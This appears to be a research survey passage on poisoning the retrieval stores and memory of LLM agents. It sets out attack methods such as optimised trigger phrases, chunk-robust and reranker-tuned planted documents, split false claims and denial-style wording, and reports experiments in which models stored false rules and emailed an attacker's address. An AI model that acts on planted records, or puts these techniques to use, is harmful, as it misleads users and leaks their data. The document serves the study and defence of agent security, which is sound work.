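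In AgentPoison, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker plants a few records and chooses a trigger phrase. An optimisation procedure searches for a phrase that makes the vectors of requests containing it close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The planted records also contain the phrase, so they are the nearest neighbours of any request that includes it. Requests without the phrase still retrieve legitimate records.

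Chen and colleagues tested this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the body of the paper reports that the search returned planted records in 82% of cases and the whole attack worked in 63%. Assuming the attack can't work without retrieval, it succeeded in about three-quarters of the cases where the search returned planted records. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

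In other respects, AgentPoison requires more of the attacker than PoisonedRAG does. The attacker has to get the trigger phrase into the victim's request, as in the later MemPoison attack, and works out the phrase with full access to an embedding model. That model can differ from the victim's, because the phrases often worked on other embedding models too, including a closed one from OpenAI.

### Chunking and reranking

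Both attacks ran against vector search alone, but systems in use often have more stages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference those stages make by running the same attacks on vector search alone and on a pipeline that adds chunking and reranking.

In reranking, a second model reads the query and a candidate chunk together and scores how well the chunk matches the query. This takes longer than comparing two stored vectors, so the software reranks only a shortlist and keeps the few highest-scoring chunks. The table shows attack success with GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

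| Attack | Vector search only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The system also recovered most of its accuracy. In the full pipeline, it answered about 40% of the questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, compared with 45% without an attack.

Nie and colleagues give two reasons why the first three attacks fail. First, a chunk boundary can split the planted text, separating the words that match the query from the false claim. To measure the loss, they divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to it. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was only 0.32 with 128-character chunks. Second, rerankers give higher scores to passages that make sense by themselves and answer the question directly, which a text tuned for vector similarity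 may not do.

The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Zou and colleagues aimed for false passages of about 30 words, which should fit whole in a 512-character chunk. For planted texts of that length, the reranker probably causes most of the drop unless the chunks are very small.

CRCP, the last row of the table, is Nie and colleagues' own attack, which they designed for the longer pipeline. It tunes the planted document against several chunk sizes at once, so that each piece still makes sense after the document is split. It also tunes the document against both the vector search and a reranker. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact models or chunk size, but in the main version they need openly available models of the same type to tune the document on.

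Across three datasets and six language models, CRCP succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases. Its success rate stayed at 70% or above even with 128-character chunks and late chunking, where the embedding model processes the whole document before the software splits it. Late chunking makes the attack harder because the surrounding text affects every chunk's vector.

Chunking and reranking therefore protect well against text written for a simpler system, but much less against text written to account for them. I don't expect a better reranker alone to change this, because a reranker also scores relevance, and a false passage that states its answer clearly is likely to score high.

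### Keyword search and the subject of the store

Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a keyword score. The usual keyword method, BM25, rewards exact matches between the words of the query and those of the passage, and rare words count for more. Thornton combines the two as

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d),$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the vector score and $\hat{b}$ the keyword score, both rescaled for each query to run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and $\alpha = 1$ gives pure vector search.

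In the supplier example, suppose the lowest similarity in the whole store is 0.26, so rescaling turns 0.26 into 0 and 0.86 into 1. Suppose also that the false notice shares few exact words with the query. With keyword scores invented for illustration and $\alpha = 0.5$, the ranking changes.

| Passage | Similarity | Rescaled | Keyword score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
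| Old invoice | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Payment rules | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| False notice | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The notice falls from first place to fourth, and the agent again reads the payment rules. But if the attacker rewrites the notice to match the contract's keyword score, the notice returns to first place with a combined score of 1.00.

Thornton got similar results with an attack that needs the search to return two planted documents together. He tested it on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Pure vector search with $k = 5$ returned both planted documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid search never returned both, at any of the three values of $\alpha$ he tried. He then tuned the documents for both vector similarity and keywords, and the search returned both in all 25 attacks.

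The 20% to 44% success rate that his abstract gives for this stronger attack isn't comparable to the 38% for pure vector search. The 20% to 44% counts only attacks that also stayed hidden, meaning that the planted documents appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. By that stricter standard, the original attack on pure vector search succeeded in 6% of cases. The stronger attack also ran on a sample of just 2,000 documents, where fewer legitimate documents competed with the planted ones, so its success rate on the full store could be lower.

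Thornton did not test PoisonedRAG. A passage that begins with the user's question contains nearly all of the query's words, so keyword search may well help that attack.

The subject of the store also affects how often planted text comes back for harmless queries. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, Thornton reports 0% overall success for all 25 attacks. The search returned both planted documents every time, and the attacks failed only because the documents also came back for at least 92% of the harmless queries, on average. Text about breaking into systems resembles much of the other text on a security site, but in an encyclopedia it is the closest match for anything to do with security. A general store may make such an attack easier to notice, but it doesn't keep the text from reaching the model.

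A small trial on 156,777 documents from a network security company suggests that attackers gain from knowing which store they are targeting. None of three attacks prepared for other stores got a document returned. When Thornton prepared three attacks with the embedding model used by the company's index, all three ranked first or second. Both the embedding model and the store's vocabulary changed between the two sets of attacks, so the trial can't separate their effects.

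### Two planted passages among ten

More legitimate text in the context should also weaken an attack, and it does for PoisonedRAG. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted up to two passages per question and retrieved ten, so at least eight were legitimate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash answering, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32% of questions from Natural Questions, 76% from HotpotQA and 51% from MS-MARCO. Its 97% success rate on Natural Questions came from a test that used a different model and in which planted passages made up nearly all the retrieved text.

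Their own attack reached 88%, 90% and 83% under the same limits. It splits the false claim between two passages, neither of which gives the false answer to the user's question. In one example, the user asks who won the 2018 World Cup. One passage gives a false winner for a different tournament, and the other claims that the same team won both tournaments. A model that reads both passages can infer the false answer.

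Such an attack works only if the search returns both passages, which it did in 95% to 100% of cases with each of three embedding models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues place words from the expected question at the beginning and end of each passage. When they reworded every question in five ways without changing the passages, the search still returned both at least 99.8% of the time, so the attacker evidently doesn't need to predict the exact wording of a query.

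This is the strongest evidence that a few planted passages can prevail over a majority of honest ones, but the result depends on access to the target system that some attackers lack. The researchers added phrases to make the passages look authoritative, and they chose those phrases by putting about 42 trial questions to the system for each question they attacked. An outsider can run such trials on a public chatbot but perhaps not on a company's internal agent. When the researchers used one fixed pair of phrases for all questions, the success rate with Gemini fell to 50%, 65% and 22%.

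The results also concern vector search, so they don't contradict the findings of Nie and colleagues or Thornton. The repeated question words would probably also help in a keyword search. Small chunks could separate these words from the claim they are meant to support.

### Reads without a ranking

None of these obstacles apply when the software loads a file at the start of every session, as Claude Code does with its memory index. A line planted in that file automatically meets the retrieval condition, so the attacker only has to meet the generation condition.

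The index loads only up to a limit, so its lines do compete to some extent, by position in the file rather than by rank. A new line near the top of a full index pushes the last one past the limit, much as the false notice displaced the payment rules. But a line that loads every time will usually be irrelevant to the task, whereas a search returns a planted record when its subject comes up. The model may be more likely to use text that answers its current question.

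Agents that write their own queries fall somewhere in between. The attacker has to match wording that the model makes up during the task, though the results for reworded questions suggest that this is a weak obstacle. The agent may also search many times. If each search had an independent probability $p$ of returning a planted record, the probability that at least one of $n$ searches did so would be

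$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and five searches, that is about 67%. Searches within one task tend to be similar, so the true figure would usually be lower, though not below the probability for a single search. What the agent reads can also shape its next query, so one planted passage might supply the terms that lead to another.

Some agents don't use similarity to choose what to read. A coding agent can list a folder and open the files whose names look useful, or search for an exact word and read every line that contains it. Yang and colleagues' retrieval operator $\rho$ can also describe these reads, but they may not rank results by score or return a fixed number $k$. To reach the agent, a planted file needs a promising name or a word that the agent is likely to search for. Unlike the cosine formula, the model could use information about who wrote a file when choosing what to open, if the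 listing includes it.

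## How retrieved text changes the agent's reasoning and actions

When a search returns the false notice about the supplier's bank account, the notice enters the agent's context along with the user's request and the agent's standing instructions. It does no harm unless the model uses it. Models often use such text, though how often depends on the claim, its wording, the model and the user's request.

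### Instructions and records in one context

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. For example, a program can send a database a command with a placeholder and supply a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, which is why prompt injection is possible. Developers train models to give the user's text and tool results different weight, but models learn this only from examples, and nothing guarantees that they will do it every time.

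Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of text by how it sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from somewhere else. They built probes that read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model assigns to a passage. Text that imitated a trusted role produced an internal state like that produced by real text from that role. They then inserted forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, into user prompts and tool results. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, which almost never failed without the forged reasoning. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model wrote anything, also predicted whether an attack would work.

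These tests used prompts and tool results, so applying them to memory is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because memory systems routinely rewrite outside text as notes in the agent's own style or as statements about the user. If a model judges the source of text by its style, it may trust a stranger's claim more after the claim is saved to memory than it did on the original web page.

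Records of earlier tasks can also steer an agent by example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls an agent's tendency to repeat what its retrieved records show "experience-following". The paper treats this as useful when the records are good, because it lets an agent learn from its own work. The MINJA attack exploited the same tendency.

Labelling a record as untrustworthy may not stop a model from following it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested two OpenAI models whose memory held a false rule about copying outgoing email to an outside address. When the memory tool marked the rule as unvalidated, both models still followed it in all 50 runs. Leong then removed the mark and added a system instruction not to act on email rules from memory. GPT-5.1 followed that instruction in all 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini still acted on the false rule in all 50. So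 a model can learn to put an explicit prohibition above a retrieved rule, but we can't assume that any given model has learned to do so.

### Attention and activations

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for signs of their sleeper memory attack in six models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as a model processes text. They trained small classifiers on these activations to distinguish documents that contained the attack from documents that didn't. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random document with the attack above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer classifiers scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across the six models.

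The difference was clearest in the middle and later layers. Pulipaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers detect how the model processes the attempt to plant a memory, not just its wording.

The researchers also measured attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to what the model computes next. In every vulnerable model, successful attacks received more attention than failed ones. In the paper's scaled units, successful attacks averaged 0.8 and failed ones 0.5 in Gemma-4-26B, compared with 1.4 and 0.8 in Qwen-3.6-35B. GPT-OSS-20B also gave some attention to the attack text but never stored the false memory in the limited set of cases they tried, so a model can evidently attend to an instruction without following it.

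A classifier trained on one model's activations worked on another model only when the two sets of activations were aligned well. A simple alignment gave scores of 0.48 to 0.54, close to guessing. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's raised the scores to 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 of classifiers trained on the target model itself. The models therefore seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways.

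None of this establishes why the attacks work. Higher attention might cause a model to comply, or the same wording might produce both the attention and the compliance. Telling these apart would require changing the attention directly and checking whether the model still stored the memory. The classifiers separate attacked documents from clean ones, but this doesn't show that the model complied, since recognising and refusing an attack might also produce a clear internal difference.

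The evidence also concerns the moment when the agent writes to memory, while the attack text is still in the context. By the later session, that text is gone, and the model may see only one plain sentence about the user's preferences. A classifier that detects the original attack may not flag that sentence, and the analysis doesn't show how a model decides whether to believe it.

### Write, incorporation and activation

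Xie and colleagues built the benchmark XSPI-Bench to measure where stored attacks succeed and fail. Its 486 cases cover shopping, travel and finance. The researchers ran five models in a system similar to OpenClaw, with persistent memory, a file workspace and 14 tools. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could write to its store. The software then discarded the conversation, kept the stored state and began a new session with an ordinary request.

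Suppose there are $N$ attempts, of which $N_W$ get the attacker's material into the store. In $N_I$ of those, the later session reads it into the context, which Xie and colleagues call incorporation. In $N_A$ of those, it changes the agent's answer or action as the attacker wanted, which they call activation. The share of attempts that succeed from start to finish is then

$$\frac{N_A}{N}=\frac{N_W}{N}\times\frac{N_I}{N_W}\times\frac{N_A}{N_I}.$$

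The table shows the three rates for the shopping cases, with the average over all scenarios in the last row.

| Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
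| All models and scenarios | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

Multiplying the three averages in the last row gives about 43%, slightly more than the measured 41.9%. The formula applies to each model in each scenario, but the product of several averages usually differs from the average of the products. For example, the end-to-end rates of GLM-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B average 31.5%, but averaging each stage first and then multiplying gives 39.0%. That calculation combines Llama's high write rate with GLM's high activation rate, although neither model had both.

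GLM and Llama also have fairly similar overall rates, but for opposite reasons. GLM usually kept the attack out of the store but acted on it every time a later session read it. Llama stored nearly everything and then often failed to act on it. Without the separate rates, we might think the two models had the same weakness.

Most failed writes (71.3%) were explicit refusals. When stored material didn't reach the later context, it was usually because the agent never ran a search (79.4%). Records that the software loaded by default always reached the context, while about half of those that depended on a search did. When the model read the material but didn't act on it, the most common reason was that it kept to its existing decision criteria (52.7%).

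The write rates may not apply to attacks hidden in documents, because here the attacker's material arrived as a request to the agent. The activation rates should depend less on how the material arrived, since the later session starts with a clean request either way.

### Facts, preferences and relevance

Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded end to end in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for attacks on the agent's tool use and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each kind of text has to influence the model. The model can accept a fact as background information, but a preference has to displace the criteria it would otherwise use to choose.

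That fits the reasons for failure, and facts may also do so well because the model can't check some of them. It can check a claim about a famous event against what it learned in training, but not a supplier's account number or a user's delivery address. In many tasks, the store is the only place where it could learn such a fact.

The averages hide large differences between models. Attacks on actions succeeded 92.6% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro in the shopping cases, but never against GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 8B in the travel cases. Planted instructions are therefore more than a minor problem for some agents.

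Pulipaka and colleagues found that how often an assistant uses a false memory depends heavily on the memory's relevance to the current request. They placed 400 false memories among ordinary ones and tested each in a new conversation or task. Half of the later requests concerned a subject related to the memory, and half didn't. The table shows the range across six models of how often the assistant used a false memory once it was in the context.

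| Kind of memory | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 42% to 85% | 0% to 6% |
| Tool use | 60% to 89% | 6% to 17% |

This supports the guess that a planted record is more dangerous when a search returns it for a matching request than when it loads every time. The researchers suggest that a relevant false memory looks like useful context, so the model can follow it while appearing to do what the user asked. For example, a model can easily ignore an instruction about exported files in a conversation about holidays, but the same instruction looks like part of the task when the user asks for an export.

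The conversation memories included preferences and beliefs, and models used them far more often than the XSPI-Bench results would suggest. I think this is mostly because the tasks differ. In XSPI-Bench, the agent must choose among options under constraints, so a planted preference competes with other considerations. A stored preference may have less competition in an open conversation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to poison, mainly because it resisted saving false memories. It still used a relevant tool-related memory 60% of the time, so this resistance would offer little protection if a false memory reached its store by another route, such as an edit to a shared file.

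### Storing an instruction and acting on it

A model that stores a malicious instruction may never act on it. Leong measured storing and acting separately in 410 runs on 29 hosted models and versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the first of four sessions in each run, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. One document in the index was a false compliance memo saying that all outgoing email must also go to an outside auditor. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the last, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

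Seven of the 29 models sent email to the attacker's address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 sent one in one run of ten, while its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

Of the other eleven models, eight never stored the forwarding rule as an instruction. Three Anthropic models sometimes recorded the attacker's address, but only in a warning. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the save tool without storing the address, so a test that only counted calls to the tool would have classified them as poisoned. A content filter ended each Claude Opus 5 session before the model could decide whether to save anything.

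The remaining models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually stored the address but never sent anything to it in 40 runs each. This was weak evidence that they were safe, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no project news, and these models rarely emailed anyone. Leong therefore did another 80 runs in which the last request supplied three pieces of news and asked the agent to send the update to the team.

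| Model | Draft request: sent any email | Draft request: included the attacker | Send request: sent any email | Send request: included the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 (comparison) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

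Whenever the first three models sent an email, they included the team and added the attacker as another recipient. The user had authorised a legitimate email, and the stored rule changed who received it. Leong added the news and the permission to send at the same time, so the follow-up doesn't show which made the difference. It does show that a model can carry a dangerous instruction through many tests that give it no occasion to act on it.

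The wording of the stored record also seems to matter. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, 17 of the follow-up runs had a plain forwarding instruction in memory, and in 11 of those the agent sent email to the attacker. The other 23 runs had a warning, a request for verification, or no record of the address, and in none of them did the agent send email to the attacker. Each model wrote its own record, so this is a correlation, and an agent that stored a warning may have been more cautious for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a memory system that preserves doubts about a claim could help prevent such emails later.

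Leong's tools were simulated, and the document index held only three documents. Two were malicious and named the same address, and the third was the sensitive project document the attacker wanted. An index this small guarantees that the agent comes across the attack, so the results don't show whether a search would find it in a large index. The user also asked the agent to save rules in the first session and to review them in the last. These rates therefore describe what happens after the attacker has overcome several obstacles a real attack would face.

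Small details of the test had large effects on the results. An earlier trial on 21 models found no harmful emails in 210 runs, but its index was empty, so the agent never retrieved the malicious document. A later version had a software error that discarded the stored rule and kept only its name. When Leong restored that error, GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs, compared with all ten when the memory tool worked. Even with working software, ten runs can be too few to reveal the behavior. GPT-5.5 did not email the attacker in its first ten runs, but it did in eight of the next thirty.

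### How the wording interacts with the model

The most effective way for an attacker to present a false claim differs between models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compares five ways of writing a single planted document. The paper's own attack names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason for the denial. The paper tests all five on eight language models and three sets of 100 questions, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table shows the success rates on Natural Questions for four of the models.

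| What the planted passage does | Mistral 7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 68% | 50% | 55% | 46% |
| Cites invented authorities (AuthChain) | 87% | 65% | 60% | 38% |
| Instructs the model directly | 50% | 84% | 92% | 54% |
| Presents the true answer as outdated (CorruptRAG) | 77% | 83% | 82% | 76% |
| Denies the true answer (DenialRAG) | 89% | 79% | 69% | 44% |

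A direct instruction was one of the strongest attacks on GPT-5.2 but one of the weakest on Mistral 7B. On GPT-5.5, claiming that the true answer was out of date worked best across all three question sets. A developer who tests a new model with only one of these attacks could underestimate how vulnerable it is.

When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their own passages, the success rate fell by 17.1 percentage points on average. It also fell when the passage kept the denial but didn't name the correct answer. Earlier attacks mostly avoided naming the correct answer, which the researchers attributed to a concern that doing so might trigger the model's existing knowledge. They doubted that this precaution was necessary, and their results suggest that naming the answer helps the passage discredit that knowledge, at least in some models.

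The stronger models resisted both attacks better, especially DenialRAG. DenialRAG's average success rate was 83.5% on the four cheaper models and 53.2% on the four frontier models, a drop of about 30 points. CorruptRAG's fell by only about 12 points, from 76.5% to 64.7%. One explanation is that stronger models have more knowledge from training, which helps them detect a false denial but not a false claim that a fact has changed since then. If so, models may stay vulnerable to false updates even as their general knowledge improves. Agents still need to accept real updates, which are one of the main reasons for giving them a document index.

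Adding honest passages did little to weaken the DenialRAG attack. With Mistral 7B, its success rate rose from 87% when the planted passage was the only one to 93% when it was one of 20. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 86% to 83%. The planted passage's position among five also made little difference. PoisonedRAG's success, by contrast, dropped sharply when honest passages outnumbered planted ones, probably because a DenialRAG passage already includes a response to the evidence against it and a PoisonedRAG passage doesn't.

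The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the false answer, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. This could inflate the success rates, especially for passages that contrast the false answer with the correct one.

### Five memory systems compared

Memory systems differ in how they store and return text, so the same attack can have very different effects on the same model. Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to test GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent with five memory systems. They planted an attack in one tool result in the first session and then ran a series of ordinary tasks. In each later session, they checked whether the memory system returned any part of the attack and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

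The researchers also had a second model refine the attack for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. The table shows both versions on tasks from a single domain, such as banking.

| Memory system | Returned in later sessions: plain | Returned in later sessions: refined | Acted on once returned: plain | Acted on once returned: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 93.4% | 23.4% | 47.1% |
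| Graphiti | 33.4% | 30.6% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 71.7% | 13.9% | 29.3% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 92.8% | 23.7% | 32.1% |

Graphiti stored some form of the plain attack in 98.4% of runs but returned it in only a third of later sessions. It stores whole episodes but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored episode contained the attack word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. A store can therefore hold a lot of hostile text that seldom reaches the agent, though a different search method might return it.

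Refining the attack mostly affected what the agent did after retrieval. With Letta, the share of retrieved attacks that the agent acted on rose from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, while the retrieval rate rose by only seven percentage points. Pulipaka and colleagues' attack also needed refinement to get into memory. Attackers seem able to improve their results at every stage, so success rates from unrefined attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

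A long history of harmless records weakened the attacks. When the researchers first filled memory with about 50 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four domains, the records Letta returned never led to the attacker's goal. Memora returned the attack in 44.2% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 12.0% of those. This agrees with the earlier argument that legitimate records can crowd out false ones, though in Memora they did so far from completely.

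### The effect of many sessions

Even a record that seldom works can do harm if it stays in the store for long. Suppose a planted record enters the context in 10% of sessions and the agent acts on it in 65% of those, roughly the average activation rate in XSPI-Bench. The chance of harm in one session is then 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.065, or 6.5%. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful effect in $n$ sessions is

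$$1-(1-0.065)^n.$$

The chance that a planted record has worked at least once is about 49% after 10 sessions and about 87% after 30. The attacker gets a new chance each time the user starts a session, without doing anything more, whereas an ordinary prompt injection that the agent reads once has only one chance to work.

Real sessions aren't independent. A user who works on the same project every day may trigger the record repeatedly, while another may never ask about its subject. In the extreme case, the record works in every session for 6.5% of users and never for the rest, so the chance that a user is affected at least once stays at 6.5% however many sessions there are. The expected number of harmful sessions is the same as it would be with independent sessions, about two per user over 30 sessions, but a few users suffer all of them.

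MemoryDojo's results show some of this clustering. With Memora and a full memory, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks and 45.2% of runs. An average run had about 21 later tasks. If the attack had succeeded independently in each task at that rate, it would have affected about 68% of runs of that length. Part of the gap arises because some runs were much longer than others. The clustering was much stronger with Letta and the plain attack in a single domain, where the attack succeeded in 15.3% of tasks and only 16.7% of runs, so a record that worked once in a run tended to keep working.

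Over runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack's success rate per session fell for four of the five systems as the planted record aged. It stayed at around 15% for the fifth, Letta, probably because Letta keeps some memory permanently in the context.

### Errors that an agent stores again

The calculation assumes only one planted record. But an agent that acts on a record also produces new text, which the memory system may save. In the earlier notation, the retrieved text $c_t$ affects the session record $\tau_t$, which goes into the new memory $M_t$. Deleting the original record won't remove anything the agent has already derived from it.

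Yang and colleagues measured this by checking whether each returned attack came from the original entries or from later ones. Later entries contributed to between 18% and 40% of the retrievals with the plain attack, depending on the memory system, and to between 37% and 63% with the refined one. The benchmark deliberately leaves retrieved memories out of the saved session record, so the attack could spread only through what the agent did and wrote. It could spread more easily in a product that also saved the retrieved text. The researchers suggest that several records containing the same demand may also look like an established practice, as the key-printing code did to Claude Haiku 4.5.

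Errors can also spread through an agent's memory without an attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* describes this problem in AgentDriver, an agent that plans routes for a vehicle. Its planned path always differs somewhat from the best one, so its stored records contain errors. When the agent retrieves those records as examples, the errors can affect the next plan, which the software may then store as another example. Checking each run before saving it doesn't fully prevent this, because some errors get past even a human inspector.

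*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent also writes into a new summary. Writing each summary from the original session records, never from earlier summaries, is only a partial remedy, because an earlier summary may already have influenced what the agent did in those sessions. The paper doesn't claim that errors always grow, and a later correct experience could presumably displace a false one.

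Rewriting a memory doesn't necessarily correct it. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive repeated rewriting because they were already in the memory the model was updating. A rewritten memory can contain both a valid fact and a false one, and the false one can still mislead the agent. When the model rewrites the memory, it usually has no outside evidence to show which is wrong.

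*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracked errors inserted into conversations with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct. One round later, every validly inserted error was still in memory. On targeted questions, the errors had effects of 0.944 and 0.767 out of a maximum of 1, which faded gradually over later rounds. Inserted errors may be more noticeable or persistent than the ones agents make themselves, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes. Some errors disappeared from the models' normal answers but stayed in memory, where a more specific question could still bring them out, so checking only the normal answers would have missed them.

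## What network isolation blocks and what it leaves open

An agent without network access can't fetch a page, upload a file or receive a reply from outside. That rules out many attacks, but the agent can still read from its stores. Someone else's text can influence the agent through a store that contained the text before isolation began, that a connected process keeps adding to, or that several isolated agents share.

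### What isolation blocks

The risks OpenAI lists for giving Codex internet access include prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware or vulnerable software. Without a connection, the agent can't send a login key to a stranger or install a package that someone recently tampered with. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, includes some tools that download a program and leave it in the agent's workspace, where a later step may run it. Isolation blocks the download, but it doesn't stop the agent from running a program that is already there.

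Isolation also prevents an attacker from watching how the agent responds and adjusting the next message, so text planted in advance has to work without correction. This probably makes attacks less reliable. The InceptionRAG attack succeeded much less often when it used fixed wording instead of phrases tuned on the target system. But an attacker can also tune the text beforehand on a copy of the agent, as was done in MemGhost.

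All this assumes that the isolation covers the whole agent, which the default sandboxes of coding agents don't do.

### A store filled before isolation began

An isolated agent works on materials supplied before it starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the cloud version of Codex copies in the project's code and runs a setup script with internet access before the agent starts work. The container then holds the project and whatever the script fetched, including comments, instruction files and package documentation that outsiders may have written. Codex can also resume a saved container, so some of this material may be older than the task. OpenAI also prepares packages and input files in its hosted containers for agents before the agent starts.

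Turning the network off at this point is too late, because a local memory returns the same text whether the network is on or off. In the build-script example, keeping the network off for another month wouldn't remove the false note about the security check. Starting the agent with an empty memory would remove the note, but not any hostile text in the project's own files.

### A connected process that keeps filling the store

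A store soon goes out of date if nobody updates it, so organisations often let a separate process with network access refresh it, while the agent itself opens no connection. For example, a mail program copies new messages into a local folder, a crawler updates a web index, or a mirror fetches new versions of software packages.

Suppose a company cuts its agent off from the network but, every ten minutes, synchronises a mail folder that the agent reads. Anyone who knows the company's email address can then send text to the agent. If the agent can also save files to a folder that another program uploads, information can get out as well. An attacker who can see the uploaded files then has a slow two-way connection to the agent, even though the agent has no direct network access.

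Codex's default search draws on a stored index, so new pages reach the agent after a delay. This gives someone a chance to notice and remove a hostile page before the agent reads it, and it slows an attacker who wants to try several versions. But users also want recent information, and a newer option gives up some of the delay. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode, added to Codex in June 2026, that allows live search queries but lets the agent open only pages whose addresses the server has approved. Approving addresses may limit where pages come from, but it can't guarantee that everything on them is true or harmless.

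*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of the boundaries around agents, argues that memory and retrieved passages should remain observations, just like web pages and emails. In its view, once such content can steer the agent's reasoning or actions, the outside world has become part of the agent's control loop. By that standard, the agent in the mail example isn't isolated from the people who write to the company.

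### The confinement problem

Computer scientists recognised shared storage as a communication channel long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program owned by someone else on private data, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to that owner. Blocking direct messages isn't enough, because the program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or keep it until the owner next runs the program.

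One of Lampson's less obvious examples involves a system that prevents two programs from opening the same file at once. One program can send a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed. The other tries to open the file and reads the bit from whether the attempt fails. With three files, two of them used for timing, the programs can exchange a message of any length without writing any data.

Lampson divided the channels into three kinds: storage, legitimate outputs such as the bill for using the program, and covert channels not intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. He counted storage as a channel if an unconfined program could read it "either shortly after it is written or at some later time". He thought it was fairly easy to prevent the misuse of known storage, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage in the system. An agent's operators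 have the same difficulty, since its stores may include memory files, indexes, package caches and the project code.

Engineers working on Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, used a similarly broad definition. In *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a storage covert channel is any storage that one process can affect and another can sense, whatever the two are authorised to do. For example, one process can fill a system-wide table, and another can check whether it is full.

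Lampson was concerned with data leaving a confined program, but the attacks on memory use the same kind of channel to bring text in. If one program can write to a store and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second, and cutting either program's network connection doesn't prevent this.

Lampson's remedies show how far agents are from confinement in his sense. He first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next, but persistent memory exists to keep information between calls. His simplest rule was that a confined program should call no other program. He considered this impractical and replaced it with a rule that any untrusted program it calls must also be confined. By the same reasoning, an agent isn't confined if it shares a folder with an unconfined mail program.

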